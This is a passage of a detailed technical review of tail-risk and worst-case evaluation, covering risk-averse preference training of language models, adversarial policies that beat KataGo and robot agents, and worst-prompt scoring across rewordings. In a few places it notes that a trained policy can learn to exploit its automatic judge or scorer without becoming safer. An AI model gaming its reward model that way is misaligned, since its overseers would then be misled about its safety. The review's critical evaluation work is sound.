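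Each policy wrote four responses to every prompt. One model judged which response was preferable and another scored how harmful each response was. A policy earned a "combined" win only if its response was both preferred and safer, and any other result counted as inconclusive. The break-even win rate therefore depends on how often the two verdicts agree. For two equally good policies, it would be 25% if the verdicts were independent and 50% if they always agreed.

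The preference judge was also the judge in training, so a policy could do well by learning its quirks. The harm model is a better check because the researchers used it only for testing, although it comes from the same PKU project as the prompts.

### Easy and hard opponents

On random prompts, the tail depended strongly on the opponent. Only the starting model at temperatures 2 and 3 was too weak to expose a tail. A robustness ratio near 1 against these two opponents doesn't show that a policy is robust, because the same policy can have a ratio of 0.5 against a better opponent. Ratios against the low-temperature versions of the starting model and the three outside models were mostly between 0.4 and 0.8, and the policies trained with a risk measure had the highest ones.

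If an opponent is so strong that every policy loses on all of its worst prompts, every CVaR is zero and the ratios are again equal. OpenAI's o3, the fixed opponent in the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, was almost this strong. They conclude that the choice of opponent matters as much as the choice of judge, yet most evaluators keep the default. The most informative opponent is one that the policies beat on some prompts and lose to on others.

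By that standard, only about six of the eight opponents are useful. The list is also less varied than it looks, because five of the opponents are the same model, Gemma. A prompt that Gemma answers well will be hard against several of them. The largest outside model has seven billion parameters and is far weaker than the chatbots people use in late 2026. A stronger opponent would lower all the win rates and might expose failures on prompts where the policies now win easily.

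### Results by group of prompts

The table gives the combined win rate, in per cent, on the worst 12.5% of each stratum. "Neutral" policies learned from the average win rate. IPO and extragradient are training procedures, and extragradient looks one step ahead before each update. A third neutral procedure, Nash-MD, did worse than both on every stratum.

| Policy | Random | Conflict | Severe | Mild |
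|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.5 ± 1.6 | 2.4 ± 1.8 | 1.9 ± 1.8 | 2.4 ± 1.7 |
| Neutral, IPO | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| Neutral, extragradient | 27.9 ± 8.3 | 32.4 ± 7.9 | 54.9 ± 5.2 | 41.2 ± 6.3 |
| Entropic τ = 5, IPO | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 |
| Entropic τ = 10, IPO | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| Entropic τ = 5, extragradient | 36.8 ± 10.9 | 34.1 ± 7.0 | 57.2 ± 5.5 | 44.5 ± 6.7 |
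| CVaR 0.25, IPO | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
| CVaR 0.125, IPO | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

The differences between neutral and risk-trained policies are small compared with the effect of preference training itself. Even the neutral policies scored about ten times as high as the starting model on random prompts and more than twenty times as high on severe ones.

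The policy with entropic risk at τ = 10 has the best score on all four strata. Its lead is largest on random prompts, at 37.1% against 27.1% for neutral IPO, which the researchers describe as a relative gain of 37%. But the spreads overlap, and the tail contains only about a dozen prompts. It is unclear whether the ± signs stand for standard deviations across runs or 95% intervals, since the paper mentions both. If the two scores were independent, the difference would be 10 ± 15.5 points, which is compatible with no improvement in either case. Both policies answered the same prompts, so a comparison prompt by prompt could be more precise, but the tables do not include one.

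It is also unclear what the worst 12.5% consists of. If pooling meant averaging over the eight opponents for each prompt, the two weakest would raise the starting model's score to nearly 25%, far above the 2.5% in the table. The lower number makes more sense if each pairing of a prompt with an opponent counts as a separate case. The tail would then consist mainly of pairings with the harder opponents, so a policy could have a bad tail because of a few strong opponents as well as a few hard prompts. It would contain 100 of the 800 pairings, but these would come from the same set of 100 prompts, so they would provide less information than 100 independent cases.

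Horwitz and colleagues also claim that risk-trained policies have higher robustness ratios than neutral ones on every stratum. This holds for two of the five risk-trained policies when each is compared with the neutral policy trained by the same procedure. Neutral IPO, the best neutral policy, has ratios of 55.6% on random prompts, 58.9% on conflict prompts, 75.7% on severe prompts and 72.0% on mild prompts. Of the risk-trained policies, only the τ = 10 policy beats it on every stratum, with 61.9%, 64.4%, 78.4% and 74.2%. The other three risk-trained IPO policies beat it on random and conflict prompts but fall slightly short on severe prompts (74.4% to 75.6%) and mild prompts (70.5% to 71.5%). The extragradient policy with entropic risk is below neutral IPO on conflict and mild prompts, but it beats the neutral extragradient policy, which is the fairer comparison, on every stratum.

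The paper also claims that the advantage grows further into the tail on all four strata. The next table gives the gain over neutral IPO, in percentage points, for the two risk-trained IPO policies with the best average results.

| Policy and tail | Random | Conflict | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic τ = 10, worst 25% | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 |
| Entropic τ = 10, worst 12.5% | +10.0 | +6.5 | +3.7 | +2.8 |
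| CVaR 0.25, worst 25% | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| CVaR 0.25, worst 12.5% | +9.7 | +3.4 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

On random prompts, the gain grows for all five risk-trained policies. On the other groups of prompts, it hardly changes for τ = 10. For the CVaR policy, it grows on conflict prompts and becomes a small loss on severe ones.

Training on a deeper tail did not improve performance on that tail. The policy trained with CVaR at 0.125 scores 30.8% on the worst 12.5% of random prompts, compared with 36.8% for the one trained at 0.25. This is likely because the first policy learned from only one rival response out of eight, which gives a noisy signal. Part of the τ = 10 policy's lead may also be luck, because the best of five noisy results tends to overstate true performance.

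### One rival response or eight

The neutral policies in these tables were trained with one rival response per prompt, while the risk-trained policies were trained with eight. A risk measure needs several results, since the CVaR of a single number is that number. But extra responses also make an ordinary average more accurate, so the tables don't separate the effect of the risk measure from the effect of more responses. The paper's figures allow a better comparison because they include neutral policies that were also trained with eight.

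These neutral policies and the risk-trained ones were "largely indistinguishable" on random prompts, so most of the ten-point gain there probably came from the additional responses and not from the risk measure. The policies differed on conflict prompts, most clearly on severe ones, where the neutral policies had more low scores. The τ = 10 policy had the best CVaR at 0.25 on three of the four strata. This is better evidence for the risk measure than anything in the tables.

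The results in the tables and figures are hard to reconcile, though. In the tables, the τ = 10 policy gains most on random prompts and little on severe ones, while the figures show the reverse. If the neutral policies in the figures trail the τ = 10 policy by more than about four points on severe prompts, then seeing eight responses instead of one made neutral training worse on those prompts. The paper gives no reason why that would happen.

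A second difference in training may explain part of the advantage on severe prompts. The researchers made sure that each training batch for the risk-trained policies contained at least four examples from every severity group. They also say the methods sampled these groups differently. If the neutral policies trained without this rule, they trained on fewer severe examples. Testing a neutral policy with eight responses and the same sampling rule would show how much the risk measure itself contributes.

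Two more policies emphasized groups of prompts directly. One gave fixed weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 to safe, low, medium and high severity, so the most severe group received more than half of the weight. The other applied CVaR across the groups. On random prompts, both scored a few points below the policies with a risk measure over rival responses. On the severity strata, they improved on the neutral policies but were less consistent than the risk-trained ones.

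The researchers' evidence on the average score is mixed. The τ = 10 policy seems to have a higher average than neutral IPO on one response. On random prompts, its CVaR at 0.25 is 6.6 points higher and equals 61.9% of its mean, compared with 55.6% for neutral IPO. Whatever the exact CVaR is, these figures imply that its mean is between half a point and six points higher. A similar calculation gives a gain of between one and five points on the other strata.

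The paper gives conflicting results on how the risk-trained policies compare with the neutral policies that were given eight responses. The main text reports that the risk-trained policies matched or beat the neutral IPO policy against every opponent on random prompts, with safety win rates one to three points higher. The appendix reports that the neutral and group-weighted policies had the highest means on safety and on combined wins, also on random prompts. Any loss in average performance from risk training is probably small, but these results don't rule one out.

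Some of the paper's most striking contrasts are with a weaker baseline, EGPO, which the researchers downloaded instead of training themselves. EGPO scored 4.8% on the worst 12.5% of random prompts. A policy they trained with the same procedure on their own data scored 27.9%, so most of the gap between EGPO and the risk-trained policies does not come from the risk measures. The breakdown by type of harm has the same weakness because it also uses EGPO as the baseline. On severe prompts, the risk-trained policies had ratios of 0.64 or more in most of seventeen categories, against 0.26 to 0.55 for EGPO. There are also only 100 prompts across the seventeen categories, so the worst quarter of a typical category is one or two prompts.

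### What tail training costs on average

If training worked perfectly, a policy trained to maximize the mean would have the highest mean possible, and tail training on the same data could at best equal it. A tail-trained policy can have a higher mean only if ordinary training fell short of that maximum. This often happens in practice, so whether tail training lowers the mean depends on the task and on how good the ordinary training was.

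The first of these methods for language models dates from 2024 and used models that are now very old. *Risk-Averse Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2 to complete film reviews and online comments. At each step, the model completed a batch of texts and a classifier scored the completions. The model learned from the full batch at first, then gradually from only the lowest-scoring completions, because a model trained only on failures at the start has no examples of success to learn from.

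In the review task, the model had to finish a review positively, however it began. On the most negative openings, ordinary RLHF averaged a sentiment score of −1.16 and the risk-averse version −0.44, where higher is more positive. These scores varied by 0.37 and 0.51, respectively, between three training runs. GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, improved from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run. The risk-averse version also did better in two similar tasks with toxic comments.

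"Tail" had a different meaning in this experiment, because Chaudhary and colleagues selected the openings by how negative their own text was, not by how badly the model completed them. The resulting score covers only one stratum and cannot reveal failures on openings that look harmless.

They found that risk-averse training did not lower the average reward. Narrowing the training from the worst 40% of completions to the worst 20% raised the average on 5,000 test reviews from 1.57 to 1.76. Risk-averse training did increase perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a given text. On real positive reviews, perplexity was 44.3 after ordinary RLHF and 47.4 after risk-averse training, and the narrower training raised it further.

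The researchers describe the increase as marginal and take the perplexity results as a sign that the model still writes coherently. But they measured perplexity on reviews that people wrote, not on the model's own. In one of their examples, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues that the acting "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier gave this a good score. Some of the higher reward may come from the model having learned to ignore the prompt.

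In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off more directly. They trained separate copies of Pythia-70M, a very small model, with the same risk-averse method at five levels from α = 0.1 to α = 0.9. Then they scored each copy on tails of several sizes. The table shows the two extremes. Higher is better in every row, but the three tasks use different scales.

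| Task | Trained at α = | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Film reviews | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Safe answers | 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Safe answers | 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Toxic openings | 0.1 | −0.105 | −0.098 | −0.092 | −0.086 |
| Toxic openings | 0.9 | −0.292 | −0.191 | −0.121 | −0.094 |

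On film reviews, tail training clearly lowered the average score. The copy trained at α = 0.1 was better by 0.37 on the worst 20% and worse by 0.10 on the worst 80%. Because the scores are probabilities and cannot exceed 1, the full mean must have fallen by between about 0.06 and 0.12. The standard deviation between training runs was around 0.25, so a difference of 0.10 is uncertain by itself. But the three copies in between support it, because at every step as α rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the score on the worst 20% falls and the score on the worst 80% rises.

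On the other two tasks, the copy trained at α = 0.1 did better at every depth, including the worst 80%. The copy trained at α = 0.9 should have done better on the worst 80% if its training had worked well, because that training targeted almost the whole distribution. This suggests that learning from the worst responses was a more effective way to train this model on these tasks. A better-trained model might improve on its worst responses only by doing worse on the rest.

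Liu and colleagues then built a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution for each request. A small network uses α to mix five sets of adjustments to the model's parameters. This adds about 1% to the model's size and 8% to its training time. On film reviews, the model scored 0.67 on the worst 20% when set to α = 0.2, and 0.90 on the worst 80% when set to α = 0.8. Each score is close to that of the best separately trained copy. Stating the risk level in the prompt of an untrained model worked much worse.

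Such a model makes the trade-off easier to manage but does not remove it, because the user still has to pick one setting before seeing the response. It may also perform slightly worse than copies trained for each level, which won 52.5% to 56.4% of the comparisons on the safe-answer task in a check with Gemma 4 31B as judge. This check is useful because the main scores come from the same kind of automatic scorer that guided the training, and the researchers warn that a policy can learn to exploit such a scorer without becoming safer.

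### Maths problems that a model always gets wrong

Attention to the tail should also raise the mean on problems with a definite answer, because of how many developers train models on them. In their method, GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the average for that question. If every answer is wrong, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. Training on the mean can therefore stall on the questions where the model has most to gain.

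Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, tried to avoid this with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. They grouped questions into bundles of five and scored each bundle by its number of correct answers. Bundle scores differ even if the model always fails one question in the bundle, so the model receives a training signal. They then gave extra weight to the worst fifth of bundles, normal weight to the middle three fifths, and no weight to the best fifth.

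During training, RiskPO's average reward was almost the same as GRPO's, but its lower tail was clearly better, so the upper part of its distribution must have been slightly worse. On new problems, RiskPO averaged 46.65% over six sets of hard maths problems, compared with 40.41% for GRPO and 43.87% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. It also beat GRPO by 0.8 to 1.9 points on easier maths, programming and geometry.

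RiskPO's lead on hard problems depends on a few questions. Two of the six sets come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and contain 30 questions each. RiskPO solved ten in each set, while DAPO solved nine in one and eight in the other. This difference of three questions accounts for about 60% of RiskPO's lead over DAPO in the average of the six sets.

Ren and colleagues also reversed the weights to favour the best bundles. That version was ahead for the first 50 training steps and then slowed. Its score on a standard maths test rose from 52% to 54%, while the risk-averse version's rose from 52% to 56%. This supports the idea that a model doesn't learn the hard questions when training focuses on its successes.

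The bundles matter at least as much as the weights. RiskPO averaged 68.25% on two easier maths tests with bundles of five, but 65.80% without bundles, below GRPO's 66.55%. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a tail measure can distinguish little until several results are combined. GRPO was trained without bundles, so the main comparison cannot separate the benefit of weighting the tail from that of a more detailed score.

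## Opponents trained or searched for to defeat the policy

Horwitz and colleagues chose their eight opponents in advance, so their results cannot show how the policies would do against others. Any fixed list has this limit. If a policy wins 60% of its games against the hardest opponent on the list, its worst-case win rate is at most 60%, and it may be lower because an untried opponent could beat the policy more often. Adding opponents to the list can lower this upper bound but never raise it. To get closer to the true worst case, researchers search for an opponent, usually by training a second program only to beat the policy.

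Most of the evidence comes from board games, card games and simulated robots. The policies in the Go and robot studies below are reinforcement-learning agents, not language models.

### Best responses and exploitability

A best response to a policy is an opponent that does as well against it as any opponent could. Exploitability measures how much that opponent gains from the policy's mistakes. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, it is

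exploitability = best response's average payoff against the policy − its payoff if both sides played perfectly

Perfect play here means a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move a third of the time and win half their games, counting a tie as half a win.

Suppose a policy plays rock 80% of the time, and paper and scissors 10% each. An evaluator tests it against three opponents but misses a fourth opponent.

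| Opponent | In the test? | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always scissors | Yes | 85% |
| Scissors 60%, rock 20%, paper 20% | Yes | 64% |
| Each move a third of the time | Yes | 50% |
| Always paper | No | 15% |

The policy averages 66% in the test and never drops below 50%. Against an opponent that always plays paper, it wins only with scissors and ties only with paper, for a win rate of 10% + 5% = 15%. That opponent is the best response and wins 85% of the time, compared with 50% under perfect play, so the policy's exploitability is 35 percentage points. The evaluator could have found this opponent by trying each of the three moves. An opponent that mixes moves gets a weighted average of their win rates, so it can't do better than the best single move.

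A policy that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, but it would average only 50% in the same test. It cannot lose heavily to anyone, but it also cannot take advantage of a weak opponent. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) therefore scores both the average and the worst case. The 43 programs it uses come from competitions in the early 2000s, play 1,000-round matches and can adapt to the opponent's earlier moves.

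Their study also shows that a fixed list of opponents can miss part of a program's weakness. On average, a program lost 316 points per match to the most damaging of the 43 opponents on the list. The researchers then trained eight reinforcement-learning opponents against each program, and the best of the eight won 420 points on average. The loss measured with the fixed list was therefore about 75% of the loss measured with trained opponents.

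They also tested Chinchilla, a very old language model. The model predicted the opponent's next move from the history of the match, and the researchers' program played the move that beats the prediction. Against the 43 programs, this method won an average of 201 points per match, and its worst result was a loss of 46 points. The true worst case is losing all 1,000 rounds, because the method involves no randomness and an opponent with a copy of the model could predict every move.

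In small games, researchers can calculate the best response exactly, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does with linear programming. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so they have to train an opponent to approximate the best response. The amount this opponent wins is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

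A weak opponent can make a policy look safe. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), opponents trained to beat Solly, a reinforcement-learning agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, earned about 1.0 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the later versions may also have had weaknesses that this training method could not find.

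### Learned opponents in Go

The best-known search for such an opponent targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's parameters. It trained first against weaker versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

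The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It reached positions where KataGo passed too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a new adversary, which exploited a different weakness. KataGo would form a large ring of stones and fail to protect it from capture. This attack also worked against the original KataGo, without the added rule.

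| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. Even so, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

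The adversary played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs, so an evaluator who tested KataGo only against the strongest available players would have left it out.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training, and the original adversary then won none of 50 games against a new version at 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against that version at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training new adversaries against each.

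| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Same defence, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Same defence, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

In the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries, so it would have scored excellently on a test set of those attacks. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, then won 81% of its games at 512 visits. It exploited another version of the ring weakness. Human players find the different versions about equally easy to defend against,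 but training KataGo on some of them did not protect it from the others.

The same adversary won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, but a different adversary won 42% at 65,536 visits. Someone who had trained only the first adversary might have wrongly concluded that more search solved the problem, so failing to find an opponent that beats a policy is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

In the repeated rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but none of their defences had achieved this by 2024.

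### Scoring an agent against many attackers

A fair comparison of defended agents needs a new search for each agent if the best attack differs between them. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found such differences among simulated robots that learn to run or hop. Their attackers slightly alter the robot's sensor readings. They trained 432 attackers of one kind against each of six defended agents, using a different combination of settings, such as the learning rate, for each attacker. They then listed the strongest 5% against each agent. The lists had little overlap, so settings that produced a dangerous attacker for one agent often produced a harmless one for another.

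The main results use 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier work. Each agent's score is its CVaR over attackers. The tail consists of attackers instead of prompts, so at α = 0.01 the score is the average return against the strongest 23 or so. In one comparison of five agents, the agent that ranked first by both mean and median failed almost completely against some attackers.

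Normal performance poorly predicted performance under attack. On two of the three robots, the agent with the highest normal score had the lowest score against its strongest attacker. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, that agent's score fell from 5,666 to −89, while the score of Advis, the paper's own method, fell only from 4,781 to 4,111.

On Walker2d, another two-legged robot, Advis beat a rival method, SA-Reg, when the tail contained up to 2% of attackers, and lost to it when the tail was larger. Returns on this robot varied widely between episodes, so the exact α at which the ranking changed is uncertain.

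In this test, an attacker's weight in the CVaR depends only on which settings the researchers chose to try, whereas a random sample of prompts can reflect how often each prompt occurs in use. If the researchers added 2,328 useless attackers, the worst 1% would contain twice as many attackers, including weaker ones, and the agent's score would rise or stay the same even though the agent was no safer. Scores are therefore comparable only if every agent faces the same range of settings.

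### Choosing a small set of test opponents

Testing six methods against all these attackers took about 8,292 processor-hours for each robot. A developer who produces new policies every week needs a shorter test. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to select a few opponents from a large pool.

Their method starts with the results of some existing policies against every opponent in the pool. It searches for a small group of opponents, with a weight for each, so that a policy's weighted average result against the group predicts its average over the whole pool. Because the developer does not know which policies will need testing later or which opponents will matter most, the method considers many combinations of a policy and a set of weights for the full pool. It minimises the prediction error on the worst of these combinations,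 which in the experiments meant the worst 1%.

In one experiment, Morrill and colleagues raced 43 versions of a trained driver and three built-in drivers against each other in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, running each pairing 20 times. Testing a new driver against the full pool would therefore take 920 races. The method usually reduced the pool to two opponents, or 40 races, and chose the same two in 90% of its runs on different subsets of the data. One won about half of its races, which divided the field evenly. The other was weaker, and losing to it identified the worst drivers. Results against these two opponents identified the same three top drivers as results against the full pool.

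This is a good way to reproduce an average with few opponents, but it does not identify the worst opponent. The CVaR in Morrill and colleagues' method applies to errors in the test score, not to the policy's losses. A driver that beat both selected opponents and always lost to one of the other 44 would still get a high score. Those losses would barely lower the full average either, since each opponent counts for about 2% under equal weights. Measuring performance against the hardest opponents would require a short test that predicts CVaR over the pool, and a pool that includes opponents trained to defeat the policy.

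### Language models and best-responding opponents

There is less evidence on current language models, and most of it is indirect. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six of them in a version of matching pennies. The row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player chooses Left or Right. The row player wants the choices to match, and the column player wants them to differ. Foster raised the row player's prize for matching on Top and Left to as much as eight times the base prize.

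A perfect row player still chooses Top half the time, because the column player could exploit any other frequency. With the prize at its highest, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of replies when they reasoned before answering. The column player earns twice the base prize when the choices differ and the base prize when they match. By always choosing Right against these models, it would average at least 1.95 times the base prize, which is at least 30% more than the 1.5 times it would average against perfect play.

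Foster then gave the models access to a random-number generator. To measure how exploitable they remained, he split the replies to each prompt in half, chose the opponent's best response using one half, and scored it on the other, so that chance patterns in the first half would not inflate the score. Across all the games, the opponent earned about 4% to 14% more against four of the models than under perfect play. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Some models stayed predictable because they often did not use the generator. Gemma 4, for example, used it in only 7% of decisions when the prize was four or eight times the base.

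The calculation assumes an opponent who knows the exact prompt, including the order of the options. Each game was a single choice, so no opponent learned during play. Foster does not establish whether an adaptive opponent would discover these habits.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) had language models play newly generated betting games. For 27 of the games, the researchers calculated an equilibrium strategy and used it as an opponent. Five leading models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. A model that breaks even may still have weaknesses that another opponent could exploit, because an equilibrium strategy does not adapt to its opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock also breaks even against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time.

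The researchers also calculated a limited best response, which gained only about 0.06 chips per deal against the strongest models and 0.13 against the weakest. This calculation assumes that the model plays perfectly at its other decisions, so an opponent that exploited all of a model's habits at once might gain more. Neither this study nor Foster's trained an opponent over many games against a language model, so neither measured the gap between an average and a worst opponent that Lanctot and colleagues measured for Chinchilla.

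Language models can also act as the exploiter. Shadarevian and colleagues gave several models a computer opponent's written strategy. On five games with a known best response, the three leading models came within about 2% of it. When the strategy was hidden, two of them reached only 71% and 81% on a scale from the worst possible response to the best. A capable language model may therefore be able to exploit a policy whose strategy is fixed and public without special training.

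### Whether searched-for failures matter in practice

An opponent found by search may never appear in ordinary use. Many enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo or used it to analyse games since its release in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weaknesses before their attack. A sample of normal games, or a forecast based on them, would have been a better guide to how often KataGo would go wrong in a normal game. Andam and colleagues also accept that judging an agent only by its worst result can be too conservative when failures are not critical.

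But real adversaries search for weaknesses too, and they can share what they find. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack from records of the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other players have since used the attack against several Go programs. KataGo's good record in normal games was therefore a poor guide to how it would do against someone who knew the attack.

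The danger is greater when many people use the same model. Foster points out that an opponent who learns a model's habits in one negotiation or market could use them against other copies, if the prompts and settings are similar.

Results from a search for opponents that defeat the policy matter most when someone can gain from a failure, as in a price negotiation or an attempt to get harmful help from a chatbot. They matter less to a student who uses KataGo to review a game, since nobody is trying to make the program fail. In either case, a worst-case win rate should not be averaged with ordinary test results.

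A report of a failure is more informative if it includes the computation and access needed to find it. Tseng and colleagues treat the computation needed to train a successful adversary as one measure of robustness. The original ring attack took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo and required unlimited queries to a copy of the program. Without further training, the same adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. Limiting access to a model may therefore slow an attacker down, but it offers less protection once people understand the attack, since the Go expert also beat Leela Zero with it by hand.

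## Rewordings of the same request

A chatbot can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it, because two people who want the same thing rarely type the same words. To find out how much the wording matters, researchers keep the meaning of a request fixed, write it in several ways and score the model's response to each version. For every request they record the worst, the average and the best score. If s_ij is the score on wording j of request i, the worst-prompt score over n requests is

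worst-prompt score = (1/n) × Σ_i min_j s_ij

The best-prompt score uses the maximum instead.

### Developers' instructions and users' own words

Developers control part of the wording. A company with a customer-service chatbot writes one instruction and combines it with each customer's message. It can test a dozen versions of the instruction and keep the best, but it can't control what customers write. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) object that earlier studies varied only the instruction and averaged the results over the test set. They add that real requests often don't divide into an instruction and an input.

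The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions from the same results. Suppose a model answers two requests, each in a formal and a casual version.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Right | Wrong | 50% |
| Casual | Wrong | Right | 50% |

The model fails on one of the two versions of every request, so its worst-prompt score is zero. An evaluator who compares only the two averages would miss this and conclude that wording makes no difference.

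### The worst of eleven wordings

Cao and colleagues introduced worst-prompt evaluation for single requests. They took 100 varied requests from a condensed version of AlpacaEval and had GPT-4 write ten rewordings of each. People then checked every rewording and corrected it where the meaning had shifted or the language was unnatural. GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge. The win rates in the table are percentages and cover eleven wordings of each request, the original and the ten rewordings.

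| Model | Worst | Average | Best | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 4.4 | 15.3 | 36.6 | 32.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 5.4 | 20.0 | 39.9 | 34.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.2 | 21.8 | 45.3 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.4 | 19.5 | 43.5 | 38.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.8 | 24.0 | 52.1 | 47.2 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 8.7 | 31.0 | 62.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 9.4 | 29.2 | 54.9 | 45.5 |

Llama 2 70B beat GPT-4 Turbo more than half the time with the best wording of each request, but less than one time in ten with the worst. Both models are now very old.

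Cao and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust, because the standard deviation across wordings was 13.3 points for the smallest Llama model and 15.6 for the largest. But the scores of a model that nearly always loses can't vary much. The worst score was 28% of the average for the 7B model, 20% for the 13B model and 32% for the 70B model, so by this measure the largest is the most robust of the three.

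Some of each gap may be due to chance rather than wording. If a model draws its responses at random, eleven answers to the same prompt would also include a best and a worst.

### Predicting the worst wording

If developers could recognise a bad wording, they could rewrite it before the model answered. Cao and colleagues first checked whether the same wording was worst for different models. The three Llama models shared a worst wording on 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models on 13%. With eleven wordings per request, chance would give about 0.8% and 9%.

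They also compared how the models ranked all eleven wordings, using Kendall's W, which equals 1 when all rankings are identical. W was 0.24 for all seven models, 0.44 for the Llama models and 0.55 for the Gemma models. On the researchers' scale, anything above 0.5 is strong agreement, but m unrelated rankings give a W of about 1/m, so two unrelated rankings already give about 0.5. The average correlation between two models' rankings is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is 0.11 for all seven models, 0.16 for Llama and 0.10 for Gemma, so even models from the same family barely agreed on which wordings were bad.

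Information about the individual model did not help much either. A prompt's perplexity (how badly the model predicts its text) had little or no correlation with performance on about 45% of requests. On the rest, the correlation was positive about as often as negative. A small network trained on Llama 2 7B's internal activations was only slightly more accurate than chance at predicting which of two wordings would work better. When asked to choose between the best and the worst wording, Llama 2 70B was right 59% of the time and the other models about half the time.

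In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) ran rewordings of 100 requests through Llama 2 13B and recorded the model's internal representation of each wording halfway through the network. The worst wording's representation tended to be far from the original's, and larger distances tended to go with larger losses of quality (rank correlation 0.36).

The correlation compares different requests, so it doesn't show that choosing the most distant wording of a given request would find the worst one. Fu and Barez also compared the distance from the original to the worst wording with the average distance between any two rewordings. If rewordings by one language model resemble each other more than they resemble the original, even a harmless rewording would be farther from the original than from other rewordings. It would be better to compare the worst wording's distance from the original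 with the distances of the other rewordings from the original.

### Attempts to raise the worst score

Cao and colleagues tried three remedies on the Llama models. Having the model rewrite the request before answering lowered the average win rate by 10 to 14 points. Training the model to respond similarly to different wordings lowered the average slightly for all three models and raised the worst score only for the 13B model, from 4.8% to 6.0%.

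The third remedy, voting, averages the model's next-word probabilities over all eleven wordings and produces a single response. Because each request then has no best or worst version, the fair comparison is with the model's old average, not its old worst score. Llama 2 70B scored 31.4% with voting, compared with an old average of 29.2% and an old worst score of 9.4%. Relative to their old averages, two models gained two to three points and the 13B model lost almost seven. Voting also takes several times as much computation. In practice, a chatbot would have to generate the other wordings from whatever the user typed, so a poorly worded request could still affect the result.

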